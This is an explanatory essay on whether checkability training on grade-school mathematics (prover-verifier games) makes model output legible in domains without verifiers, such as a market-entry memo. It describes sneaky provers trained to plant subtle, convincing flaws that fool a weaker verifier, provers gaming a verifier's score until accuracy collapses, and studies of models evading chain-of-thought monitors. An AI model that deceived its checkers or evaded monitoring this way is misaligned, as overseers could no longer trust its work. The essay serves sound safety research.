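# Does Legibility Learned on Checkable Tasks Carry Over to Domains Without Verifiers?

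## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. People use these programs to solve problems that have known answers and, increasingly, to get advice without an answer key, which is much harder to check.

OpenAI's research summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a school problem whose solutions are easy to check. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? A correct solution goes from 3 to 9 to 45. One wrong solution gets Shawna's age right but multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36, and anyone who knows the multiplication tables can point to the bad step. Another multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, and gets 15 and then 75. That mistake is a little harder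 to see because every multiplication is correct, but a reader who goes back to the question will find it. A computer that has the correct answer can reject both solutions without reading the steps.

Suppose that the same model writes a memo advising a maker of kitchen appliances whether to enter the Brazilian market. The memo might forecast demand, describe the competitors, estimate the cost of distribution and recommend going ahead. Nobody has a correct answer to check it against. The company could wait and see whether it makes money. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an essay on which kinds of work can supply feedback for training, suggests that developers might score soft tasks (its example is a document on company culture) by their later effect on something measurable, such as profit. But profit takes years to arrive and depends on exchange rates, management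 and luck as well as on the memo, and a company that stays out learns almost nothing. The steps are hard to check too, because no calculation can settle whether the established firms will be slow to cut their prices.

Researchers have trained language models to write mathematical solutions that a weaker checker can verify, using problems that, like Shawna's, have known answers. It is an open question whether what a model learns from these problems carries over to writing the memo.

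### Rewards, verifiers and reward models

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

The cleanest source is ground truth, a trusted correct answer such as 45. A task with ground truth available at training time is a gradable task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main domains that offer it: mathematics, code that a computer can test, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, and games with a winner. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses ground truth directly. Write *y\** for the trusted answer to a question and *y* for the model's response. The reward is

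$$\text{verify}(y, y^*)$$

which in the simplest case is 1 when the response's final answer matches the trusted one and 0 when it does not. Training raises the average of this quantity over many questions, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The working that leads up to the final answer does not enter the formula.

A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a program that compares two numbers, a second trained model, or a person. Verifiers can be wrong, even in mathematics. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that rule-based verifiers sometimes reject a correct answer because it is written in a different but equivalent form, and that superficial cues can sway models that act as judges.

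A right answer can also come with invalid working. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes experiments that scrambled part of the written working in a model's training data for grade-school mathematics. At a moderate level of scrambling, the model never wrote valid working, but it still answered 75% of problems with 15 operations correctly, compared with 25% for a model trained to give answers without working. Grading only the final answers would not have detected the invalid working in the problems the model got right.

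When a task has no reference answer, developers usually turn to a reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of responses to predict which ones they prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. A reward model can therefore score the market memo, but the score predicts how much people would like the memo. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that approval does not indicate correctness on work where human judgment is systematically flawed. Such work is a central case of a domain without a verifier, meaning a kind of work for which developers have no trusted grader at training time.

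### Legibility and checkability

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, the paper behind OpenAI's summary, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an explanation legible when a person or another trusted system can understand it well enough to spot any error in it. They compare legible explanations to court opinions, which give the reasons for a ruling so that people have grounds to trust it. The definition covers only the text the reader sees. Explainability, a neighbouring field, studies how the model actually arrived at its answer. A model could find the father's age by a method nobody understands and still write a legible solution.

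Other researchers use "legibility" more loosely or to mean something else. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found the earlier definitions inconsistent. Some researchers ask whether a person can read and follow a model's working, and one uses an AI judge to look for meaningless text. The paper proposes measuring whether a weaker model can take over a partly finished solution and complete it. A market memo could pass a readability test while resting on a false premise about competitors, but it would be legible in Kirchner's sense only if the reader could find the false premise.

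Legibility in that sense is hard to measure directly, so Kirchner and colleagues define a measurable version called checkability. It is a property of a pair consisting of a prover π, the model that writes solutions, and a verifier *v*, which returns 1 to accept a solution and 0 to reject it. Let correct(*x*, *z*) be 1 when solution *z* to problem *x* reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The pair must satisfy two conditions.

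- Completeness: for every problem *x*, correct(*x*, π(*x*)) = *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1. The prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ from the same family of models as π, and every *x*, if correct(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0 then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0. The verifier rejects all wrong solutions, including those from a "sneaky" prover that sets out to fool it.

Neural networks never meet these conditions perfectly. In practice the researchers look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts the prover's correct work and rarely accepts errors under a limited set of attacks. They also concede that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility.

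A recent case in mathematics shows that a result can be accepted as correct even when its written proof is not very legible. In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page proof, drafted by its models, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The company also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to check proofs by computer. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that most mathematicians think the result is correct because the Lean code compiled, but that they had so far learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code does not correspond to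 the written paper, so the argument the computer checked is not the one people were struggling to read. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a solution.

Readable text can also be wrong. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science in *Proof by intimidation* that bad mathematicians used to be recognisable because they wrote badly and emphasised the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that signal".

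Someone who can solve Shawna's problem hardly needs a legible solution, because she can solve it herself and compare answers. A checker who could not have produced the work has only the text, and if she cannot find its errors, she must either trust it or discard it. Jan Leike, a co-author of the Kirchner paper who has since worked on the same problems at the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that people can still understand what models produce, and that much current safety work depends on this. Once they cannot, he expects safety work to resemble raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Research mathematics may already be close to that point. When OpenAI released 722 more papers in October 2026, a senior mathematician tried to read the one on a favourite problem of his and found it unintelligible, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's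 latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

### What would have to carry over

Transfer happens when a change from training on one kind of task also shows up on another kind. Sometimes the change is unwelcome, as in research described on OpenAI's alignment blog, where models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in settings unrelated to code.

The question is whether training a model on gradable tasks until a weaker verifier can check its work there also helps a weaker checker in a domain without a verifier. It helps if the checker can tell the model's correct work from its errors more reliably than it could have without the training. Completeness and soundness hold or fail over a particular collection of problems. A prover and verifier that satisfy them on school mathematics may not satisfy them on market memos, so only evidence from outside mathematics can settle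 the question.

A model that wrote its memos in numbered steps after the training would seem to have transferred legibility, but it would have carried over only a style. Better memos would not be enough either, because a memo can improve without its errors becoming easier to find. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) studies how gains from reinforcement learning transfer between verifiable and open-ended domains, but those are gains in performance, not in legibility.

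Clear steps help only a verifier that can tell when a step is false, and a small model that has learned to catch bad arithmetic may be unable to judge whether competitors will cut their prices. Soundness could therefore fail in the new domain even if the prover's habits transferred completely. A human expert might be able to judge the steps instead, in which case only the prover's habits would need to transfer.

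Kirchner and colleagues' method needs certified answers, and they expected it to be less relevant where ground truth is too hard or expensive to collect. They suggested one could hope that legibility generalises from problems with known answers to other domains. They did not study whether it does, and trained only on one dataset of grade-school problems, which they describe as relatively easy, with fairly standardised solutions. They expected that training on a diverse set of domains "could potentially lead to good generalization" to domains without labels. They also limited this hope to work whose justification people can put into words, unlike recognising a face, which is easy to do but hard to explain.

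The hope is cautious, and they support it only indirectly, by citing a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from signals that a weaker model produces. How well a strong model learns this way is a different question from whether a way of writing carries over from arithmetic to strategy, which no published study appears to have measured directly.

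Part of the reason is that soundness is hard to measure in these domains. Testing it on market memos requires knowing which memos are wrong, and the domain lacks that knowledge. Bowkis and colleagues point out more generally that nobody can directly measure how training generalises to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on that task. But a domain without a verifier is defined only as one with no trusted grader at training time, so measurement may still be possible later, if an expert assesses the work or events settle the question.

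### Why the answer matters

Overseers often need legible output most for work they cannot grade. Bowkis and colleagues take as their main example a safety assessment that estimates how likely it is that the next AI system is pursuing a hidden goal. Developers cannot safely release the system to find out, so they have to judge the argument from indirect evidence. If AI systems helped write the argument, its author may be more capable than the developers judging it. If legibility carries over, training on plentiful, checkable mathematics problems would make such arguments easier to check. If it does not, a record of clear and sound mathematical solutions might lead readers to trust a safety argument whose errors they cannot see.

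Some researchers think much useful work can proceed without an answer. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about handing AI systems the parts of safety research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help with the harder, conceptual parts. Leike thinks that decisions of taste, which nobody knows how to grade reliably, take up only a very small fraction of the time his field spends on research. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks that look gradable involve many judgment calls. A model that searches another model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to interpret and present the results. Tests can show that the code runs, but an overseer judging those choices has to rely on the reasons the model gives.

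## How checkability training works and what it achieved on mathematics

Checkability training aims to make a model's stated reasoning easy for a weaker reader to check. Developers train two language models against each other over several rounds. A large prover writes solutions, and a small verifier learns to tell which are correct.

The idea comes from *Learning to give checkable answers with prover-verifier games*, a 2021 paper by Cem Anil, Guodong Zhang and colleagues. In their game, the prover always argued that the answer to a yes/no question was yes, whether or not that was true. Suppose the question is whether a maze has a way out. If it does, the prover can draw the route and the verifier can follow it. If it does not, any route the prover draws must cross a wall, so a verifier that checks for crossed walls can learn the truth even though the prover is rewarded only when the verifier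 says yes. The outcome also depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier first commits to a rule such as "accept only unbroken routes", the prover's best reply is to find real routes. If the prover commits first, drawing real routes only for the solvable mazes would help the verifier reject all the others, so the prover may do better with drawings that reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues proved that different versions of the game settle into better or worse outcomes, and they tested it in toy experiments.

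### Payoffs and the theorem

A school mathematics problem has many possible answers, so Kirchner and colleagues had the prover choose an answer as well as argue for it. They also gave it two roles. In the helpful role it should be correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role wrong and convincing. The verifier gives each solution a score between 0 and 1, which they call its convincingness. Write *h*(*x*) for the helpful solution to problem *x* and *s*(*x*) for the sneaky one. The verifier's payoff is

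$$R_V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x,h(x)),\, \text{correct}(x,h(x)))\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x,s(x)),\, \text{correct}(x,s(x)))\big]$$

where ℓ is a penalty that vanishes only when the score equals the truth, 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The prover's payoff must satisfy two conditions. A solution that fits the assigned role always earns more than one that does not, and among solutions that fit the role, a higher score from the verifier earns more.

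Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only over provers of the same family because they wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a given size, design and training. They proved that a prover and verifier satisfy both completeness and soundness exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first, the prover gives its best reply, and neither gains by changing. The central step of the proof is that if the verifier accepted even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover could earn a higher reward by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

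The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models can represent only some of those functions, and training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used GSM, a set of grade-school word problems, and added 100,000 validated synthetic examples from ChatGPT. They split the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computing power spent on initial training on text. Each round has four steps, all of which use the known answers.

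1. **Collecting solutions.** In the first round the solutions come from the starting prover. Later rounds mix these with solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. The known answers sort the solutions, so that half of those from each prover are right and half are wrong.
2. **Training the verifier.** A fresh copy of the small model learns to compare two solutions to the same problem. It gives each a score *V*, and the difference between the scores sets how confidently it ranks one above the other. The known answer tells the training procedure which solution should rank higher.
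3. **Training the prover.** A fresh copy of the large model receives a problem and one of the two roles, chosen at random. The sneaky instructions ask for a detailed, coherent explanation containing a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and forbid pointing the flaw out. Reinforcement learning then raises the prover's reward, which depends on the verifier's score and on whether the final answer matches the known one.
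4. **Stopping.** In the main runs a round ended once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Someone has to know which solutions are wrong to see that this has happened.

The sneaky prover's successes then go into the next verifier's training data. Each new prover starts from the same initial model and could easily rediscover an old trick, so the verifier also trains on solutions from every earlier round.

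The reward that worked best is the signed relative convincingness reward. For each problem and role the prover writes a batch of solutions, and *V′* is a solution's score minus the batch average. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} c \cdot k \cdot V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *c* is +1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 if it does not, and *k* is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions that score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 after the average is subtracted. If the first is correct and the second is wrong, they earn 1.5 and −0.5. The other two earn −1 each, even if they are correct. An unconvincing correct solution can therefore earn less than a mildly convincing wrong one, which breaks the first condition of the theorem. Kirchner and colleagues chose to put convincingness ahead of correctness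 because it made training converge better.

As in RLVR, "correct" here means only that the final answer matches the known one. So even on mathematics, the training checks the reasoning only as well as the verifier learns to.

### What happened to the solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover on final answers alone. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and solved each question in several different ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible, though still correct.

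They then tested how well people could check the provers' solutions. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without scratch paper or a calculator. Each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions and got no feedback on their judgments. The researchers dropped four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. They also left out problems that a prover always or never solved, about a third of the total in each round.

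According to OpenAI's summary, people made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as they did when checking less optimised solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful. Over the rounds of checkability training, by contrast, the helpful prover got more problems right, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and it had achieved about half the accuracy gain that comes from training on answers alone.

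The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it has to be legible as well as correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% with the legibility requirement and 80% without it. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text.

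The researchers were surprised that solutions trained to suit a small model also suited people. This is a kind of transfer from one reader to another within the same subject. The time limit caused most of the difficulty for the human readers. Most adults can solve a grade-school problem given a few minutes, so the contractors, unlike many readers of a market memo, could have done the work they were judging.

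The flaws in the wrong solutions also became subtler. Early in round 1, the verifier gave a high score to a passage that answered a question about unsold lemonade by explaining that lemonade is a sweet drink and speculating about why Alex had decided to sell it. By round 3 the flaws were small. In one problem, two flatmates paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon and costs $50 a gallon. The sneaky solution's only mistake is dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads to four gallons instead of three and a share of $100 per flatmate instead of $75. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the solutions piece by piece, the average piece became more valid over the rounds, while the worst piece stayed very poor.

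The verifier grew harder to fool. The researchers tested it by training new sneaky provers, separate from the helpful one, with three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues describe these attacks as far from complete, and they know of no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

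### When the verifier is the wrong size, or learns the wrong thing

The size of the verifier made little difference between roughly a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover ended up both weak and hard to follow. Its solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeatedly introduced "useful concepts", multiplied 3 by 5 to get 190, and concluded that he had paid $385. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover became accurate but illegible.

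Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have made these runs succeed, but they suggested reasons for both failures. They proposed that a verifier that is too weak may be unable to verify anything, while one that closely resembles the prover makes mistakes that the sneaky prover can predict. If these reasons are right, the gap between prover and verifier has to suit the task.

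Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gives the prover the verifier's score only when the solution fits the prover's role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. This reward follows the theorem more closely, but training with it worked less well. They think the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, so the verifier could rely on style instead of looking for errors. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. The model could guess easily throughout training under this reward, whereas under the signed reward it could guess easily in the early rounds but was close to chance by the last. A verifier that relied on style would also accept a well-organised memo with a false premise.

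### Rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version in which the prover's reward doesn't depend on known answers. The prover has no assigned role, and its reward is the verifier's score. They call this iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Ordinary training on human preferences has the same structure, with a reward model in the verifier's place.

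Training for a high score improves the prover's answers at first. Eventually the prover finds wrong solutions that score well, and its accuracy collapses. The researchers stopped each round when accuracy fell below 20%, then trained the next verifier on right and wrong solutions from the whole round. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds. Larger verifiers let the prover reach a higher peak accuracy, and verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute gained most from the repeated rounds. But verifiers trained this way resisted other kinds of attack only some of the time.

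In a pilot study, people's accuracy at checking solutions showed no significant change across three rounds of this training. Ten people had a minute for each solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. Practice would have made later rounds look easier to check and fatigue would have made them look harder, so the pilot cannot show whether legibility changed. The same pilot also measured how well people could check solutions from a prover trained against a verifier of its own size, and found that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch as the rounds went on. The findings about the helpful prover come from the larger study.

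The convincingness-only runs are the closest test so far of checkability training without ground truth. The prover's reward no longer used the known answers, but the verifier still learned from labelled solutions, and the researchers still used the answers to decide when to stop. A market memo has no known answer or labelled solutions, so its score would have to come from a reward model, a written rubric or another model's opinion, and nobody could see accuracy falling in time to stop the round. The runs suggest that with a weak verifier and no outside check, the prover's memos might keep getting more convincing after they had stopped getting better.

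Kirchner and colleagues list unsupervised signals, such as whether a model's separate attempts at a problem agree, as an important direction for later work. They also cite a more encouraging result by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained only to be persuasive could help weaker models and non-expert people reach correct judgments. Much of that research used questions about a fictional story, where a debater can support a claim with a verified quotation from the text, which isn't possible for a forecast of a competitor's prices.

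### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested having one model find the answer and a second write it up legibly, and Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first train a solver to get answers right, then stop training it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role, it must argue convincingly for a wrong one.

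Kirchner's completeness requires every answer to be right, so a model that makes honest mistakes on hard problems fails the test even if its correct solutions are easy to check. Kim and Lee drop that requirement. Their completeness requires the verifier to accept the translation whenever the answer is correct, and their soundness requires it to reject every possible wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Their theorem states that the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers, the verifier accepts the translator's correct translations, and the verifier rejects all wrong solutions. A solver that is often wrong can still be part of an equilibrium, since the verifier will reject its wrong answers.

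The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, as verifier, with 16,000 grade-school problems. The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the 1,024 test problems. The accuracies on those problems were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
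| Single prover trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee's new method almost eliminates the loss of accuracy, though the comparison probably makes it look better than it is. The single prover they compared it with lost far more accuracy than Kirchner's did, which they acknowledge may be partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They ran no human evaluation. Their evidence for legibility is that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured. When they tried a verifier a third of the size, they saw limited improvement.

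The method does not reduce the need for ground truth, which limits its use on work without known answers. The solver and the verifier both train on known answers. The sneaky translator receives the right answer so that it can avoid it. The faithful translator's reward also depends on whether the solver was right, because it loses points for being convincing about a wrong answer. Keeping the solver's answer is easy to define when the answer is 45, but harder when a memo concludes "enter the market, but only through a partner, and not before the election". A translator could keep the recommendation to enter and lose the conditions.

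The separation could still help transfer, because the translator never has to solve the problem and so might learn something closer to a general skill of explaining. Kim and Lee tested the translator only on grade-school mathematics.

### Written reasoning under ordinary training

Since 2024, most research on whether people can follow a model's work has turned to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In Kirchner's experiment, the chain of thought and the solution were the same text. Current reasoning models usually write long reasoning and then a separate answer, and developers read the reasoning to catch bad behaviour. They want it to be monitorable, and OpenAI's researchers define monitorability as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Monitorability is related to legibility but cannot replace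 it, because a reader could learn from the reasoning that a model plans to cheat and still be unable to find an honest mistake in its answer.

Kirchner and colleagues warned that training a model's private reasoning to look good might teach the model to hide its intentions, so it may be safer to keep the reasoning separate and train only the write-up.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs alone. It also noted an industry-wide worry that changes in training or further scaling could erode this advantage. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two proxies for this danger. One is how well a model can solve problems without written reasoning, and the other is controllability, or how far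 it can reshape its reasoning when told to. Models did better without written reasoning if their initial training had made them better at predicting text or if their architecture had been changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise controllability. OpenAI's researchers call the proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

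According to the Russian business outlet Инк, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and in some trials the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. Инк also reports that in OpenAI's earlier work, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a larger one with a short chain and was easier to monitor, but used more computing power. This resembles the legibility tax, except that the developer gives up computing power instead of accuracy.

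The November study found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, but an earlier study found that it lowered it. In March 2026 OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The accompanying research asked models to follow rules while they reasoned, such as working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that success ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models and that training with verifiable rewards cut it by more than a factor of ten. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise describes better monitorability as a possible side effect of RLVR. The effect probably depends on the models and the kind of training, and none of these results is safe to use as a general rule.

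In the March figures, the same models followed such rules in their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, so the text a reader receives is much easier to steer than the reasoning behind it. This could help developers who use checkability training to make write-ups legible, but if training can easily steer answers towards clarity, it can presumably steer them towards persuasiveness as well.

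*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using labels or a monitor. The method improved monitorability in all three models it was tried on. Their reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it or rewarded it for getting past a monitor. Because the reward needs no ground truth, a developer could also apply it to market memos. It would tie a memo more closely to the reasoning behind it, but if that reasoning rested on a false belief about competitors, the memo would match the reasoning and both would be wrong.

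## What it means for a domain to have no verifier

Some claims in a model's market memo are easier to check than others. If the memo counts three established firms in Brazil and there are five, a clerk could find the mistake in a trade register in an afternoon. If it assumes that those firms will keep their prices up, a register won't help, but the company may find out within a year of entering the market. If it assumes that the owners should accept a thin margin for the sake of growth, there may be no fact to check that against.

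A domain has no verifier when developers have no trusted grader for its work at training time. The reasons differ from claim to claim. A check may cost too much, or the truth may not be known until later. Experts may disagree about what counts as good work, or recognise it without being able to explain how. For some claims there is no fact to check. The reason matters because if developers can get a grader by spending more or waiting longer, they can train on the work itself and have less need for legibility to carry over from mathematics.

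### What makes a task easy to verify

Checking a solution is often easier than producing one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits the general population.

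Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make training easy:

1. **Objective truth:** everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. **Speed:** a checker needs only a few seconds for a solution.
3. **Scale:** a checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. **Low noise:** the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
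5. **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Grade-school mathematics with an answer key has the first four properties. Each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging over many examples gives a graded score. A market memo scored by later profit does badly on nearly all the properties, because profit is a slow and noisy signal and a company rarely enters the same market twice.

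Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens his evidence, because a record of mostly easily verified tasks contains little information about progress on hard-to-verify ones.

Work done in advance can make checking easier. An answer key makes any answer to a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of test cases saves people from reading code line by line. Once someone has written the key, it can be used on any number of solutions. Market memos concern different companies in different years, so a key for one would be of little use for the next, and nobody could write the part covering the forecasts until the events had happened.

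The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that when a model's work can't be verified, its skill must come from the "neural net magic of generalization" or from weaker methods such as imitation. He thinks this is why models improve quickly at mathematics and code and lag at creative and strategic work. If he is right, much of a model's skill at writing memos already comes from transfer, though the legibility of those memos may not.

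### Disagreement, and judgments without words

*Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on evaluating what AI systems can do, calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether a clear goal has been met.

Two consultants might disagree about a memo because they have different goals or because they predict different outcomes. If one wants the company to grow and the other wants it to avoid debt, the owners can settle the matter by choosing a goal. If both want the highest profit over ten years but disagree about whether doing business in Brazil will produce it, one of them is wrong, and no decision by the owners will show which. A survey of consultants might return the same split vote in both cases, so disagreement among graders does not by itself show that a question has no answer.

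Wei's first property does not distinguish these cases, because he calls it objective truth but defines it as agreement. Experts can agree on a wrong answer, and they can disagree about a question that has a definite answer, such as whether an unproved conjecture is true.

Kirchner and colleagues excluded face recognition from the domains to which they hoped legibility would transfer. The task has ground truth, because a developer with labelled photographs can grade every answer, but it lacks a written justification that a reader could check. A stranger cannot test "I know her by her eyes." An experienced buyer's sense that a Brazilian distributor is unreliable may be similar. The distributor's later conduct would show whether the buyer was right, but the buyer might have no argument to write into the memo.

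*LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) separates properties whose ground truth is human judgment, which are easy to verify, from properties whose ground truth is in the world, which are hard to verify. Whether a joke is funny is a property of the first kind. People's judgment settles it, so nobody needs an argument, and a reward model suits it well. The owners of an appliance company mostly need to know about properties of the second kind.

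### When the answer depends on something missing from the question

Some questions leave out information that the right answer depends on, and others have no fixed answer at all. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this difference a mathematical form. Let *X* be the prompt and *Y* the target output. The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the prompt, and the mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The reliability ceiling is the fraction removed:

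$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Majumdar proves that no model that sees only the prompt can exceed this ceiling, whatever its size or design. The proof rests on the rule that processing a message cannot add information that the message lacked. He then splits the shortfall in two:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

Here δ*ᵣ* is the resolvable gap, which more information could close, and δ*ᵤ* is the subjective gap, which nobody can close because the missing information has no fixed value.

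Suppose a company asks a model for a figure and a yes-or-no decision. The figure could take any of eight equally likely values, and the prompt determines which one is correct. The decision depends on the owners' appetite for risk, which the prompt omits, and either answer is equally likely. The prompt determines three of the four bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is 3/4. The missing quarter is resolvable if the owners have a settled attitude to risk, because they can add it to the prompt, and subjective if they don't.

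Majumdar sorts tasks by these gaps. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code have neither gap, so they are fully verifiable. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only a resolvable gap, so they are "ideally verifiable". Tasks with a subjective gap are unverifiable. His examples include creative writing and open-ended advice, which would cover the market memo.

Missing information limits verifiers too. Suppose a bold business owner and a cautious one send the same prompt and receive the same memo, which advises entering Brazil. The advice is right for the bold owner and wrong for the cautious one. A program that takes only the prompt and the memo as input, and always gives the same verdict on the same text, must be wrong about one of them. More computing power would not help, because the input does not include whether the owner is bold or cautious.

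Majumdar also compares the best scores on published benchmarks. The leading models' scores have converged well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks, but are nearly perfect on the mathematics benchmarks where they have converged. This pattern fits his theory, but unreliable grading of writing could also hold scores down.

The theory leaves out the resources checking takes and the wait for an answer. Under the theory, a formal proof counts as fully verifiable even if checking it would take more computation than anyone has. Forecasts fit neither gap well, since next year's blender prices are not a matter of taste but nobody can add them to the prompt yet. A single matter of taste also makes a whole task unverifiable under the theory, even if a checker could test nearly every other sentence of the output. To find out how much of a memo a checker could test, one has to assess its parts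 separately.

### A market memo, line by line

The table below takes six lines that such a memo might contain.

| Line in the memo | What a checker can do today | What a checker can learn later | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling 40,000 blenders a year at a margin of $12 each repays the $2.4 million outlay in five years. | Redo the calculation | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Three firms hold 70% of the market (with a trade report cited). | Read the report and compare other sources | Whether better data revise the figure | Usually nothing |
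| Sales will reach 40,000 a year by the third year. | Examine the assumptions | Actual sales, if the company enters | Sales, if it stays out |
| The three firms will not cut their prices. | Look at how they treated earlier entrants | Their response, if the company enters | Their response, if it stays out |
| Entering Brazil will earn more than expanding at home. | Compare the estimates | The profit from the option chosen | The profit from the other option |
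| A one-in-five chance of losing the outlay is worth taking. | Ask the owners how much risk they accept | Whether they regret it | Whether they ought to accept it |

The arithmetic is the part most like a school problem. A spreadsheet will confirm that 40,000 times $12 is $480,000 a year, or $2.4 million over five years. It will not show that the model left out import duty, because the calculation is correct for the numbers it contains.

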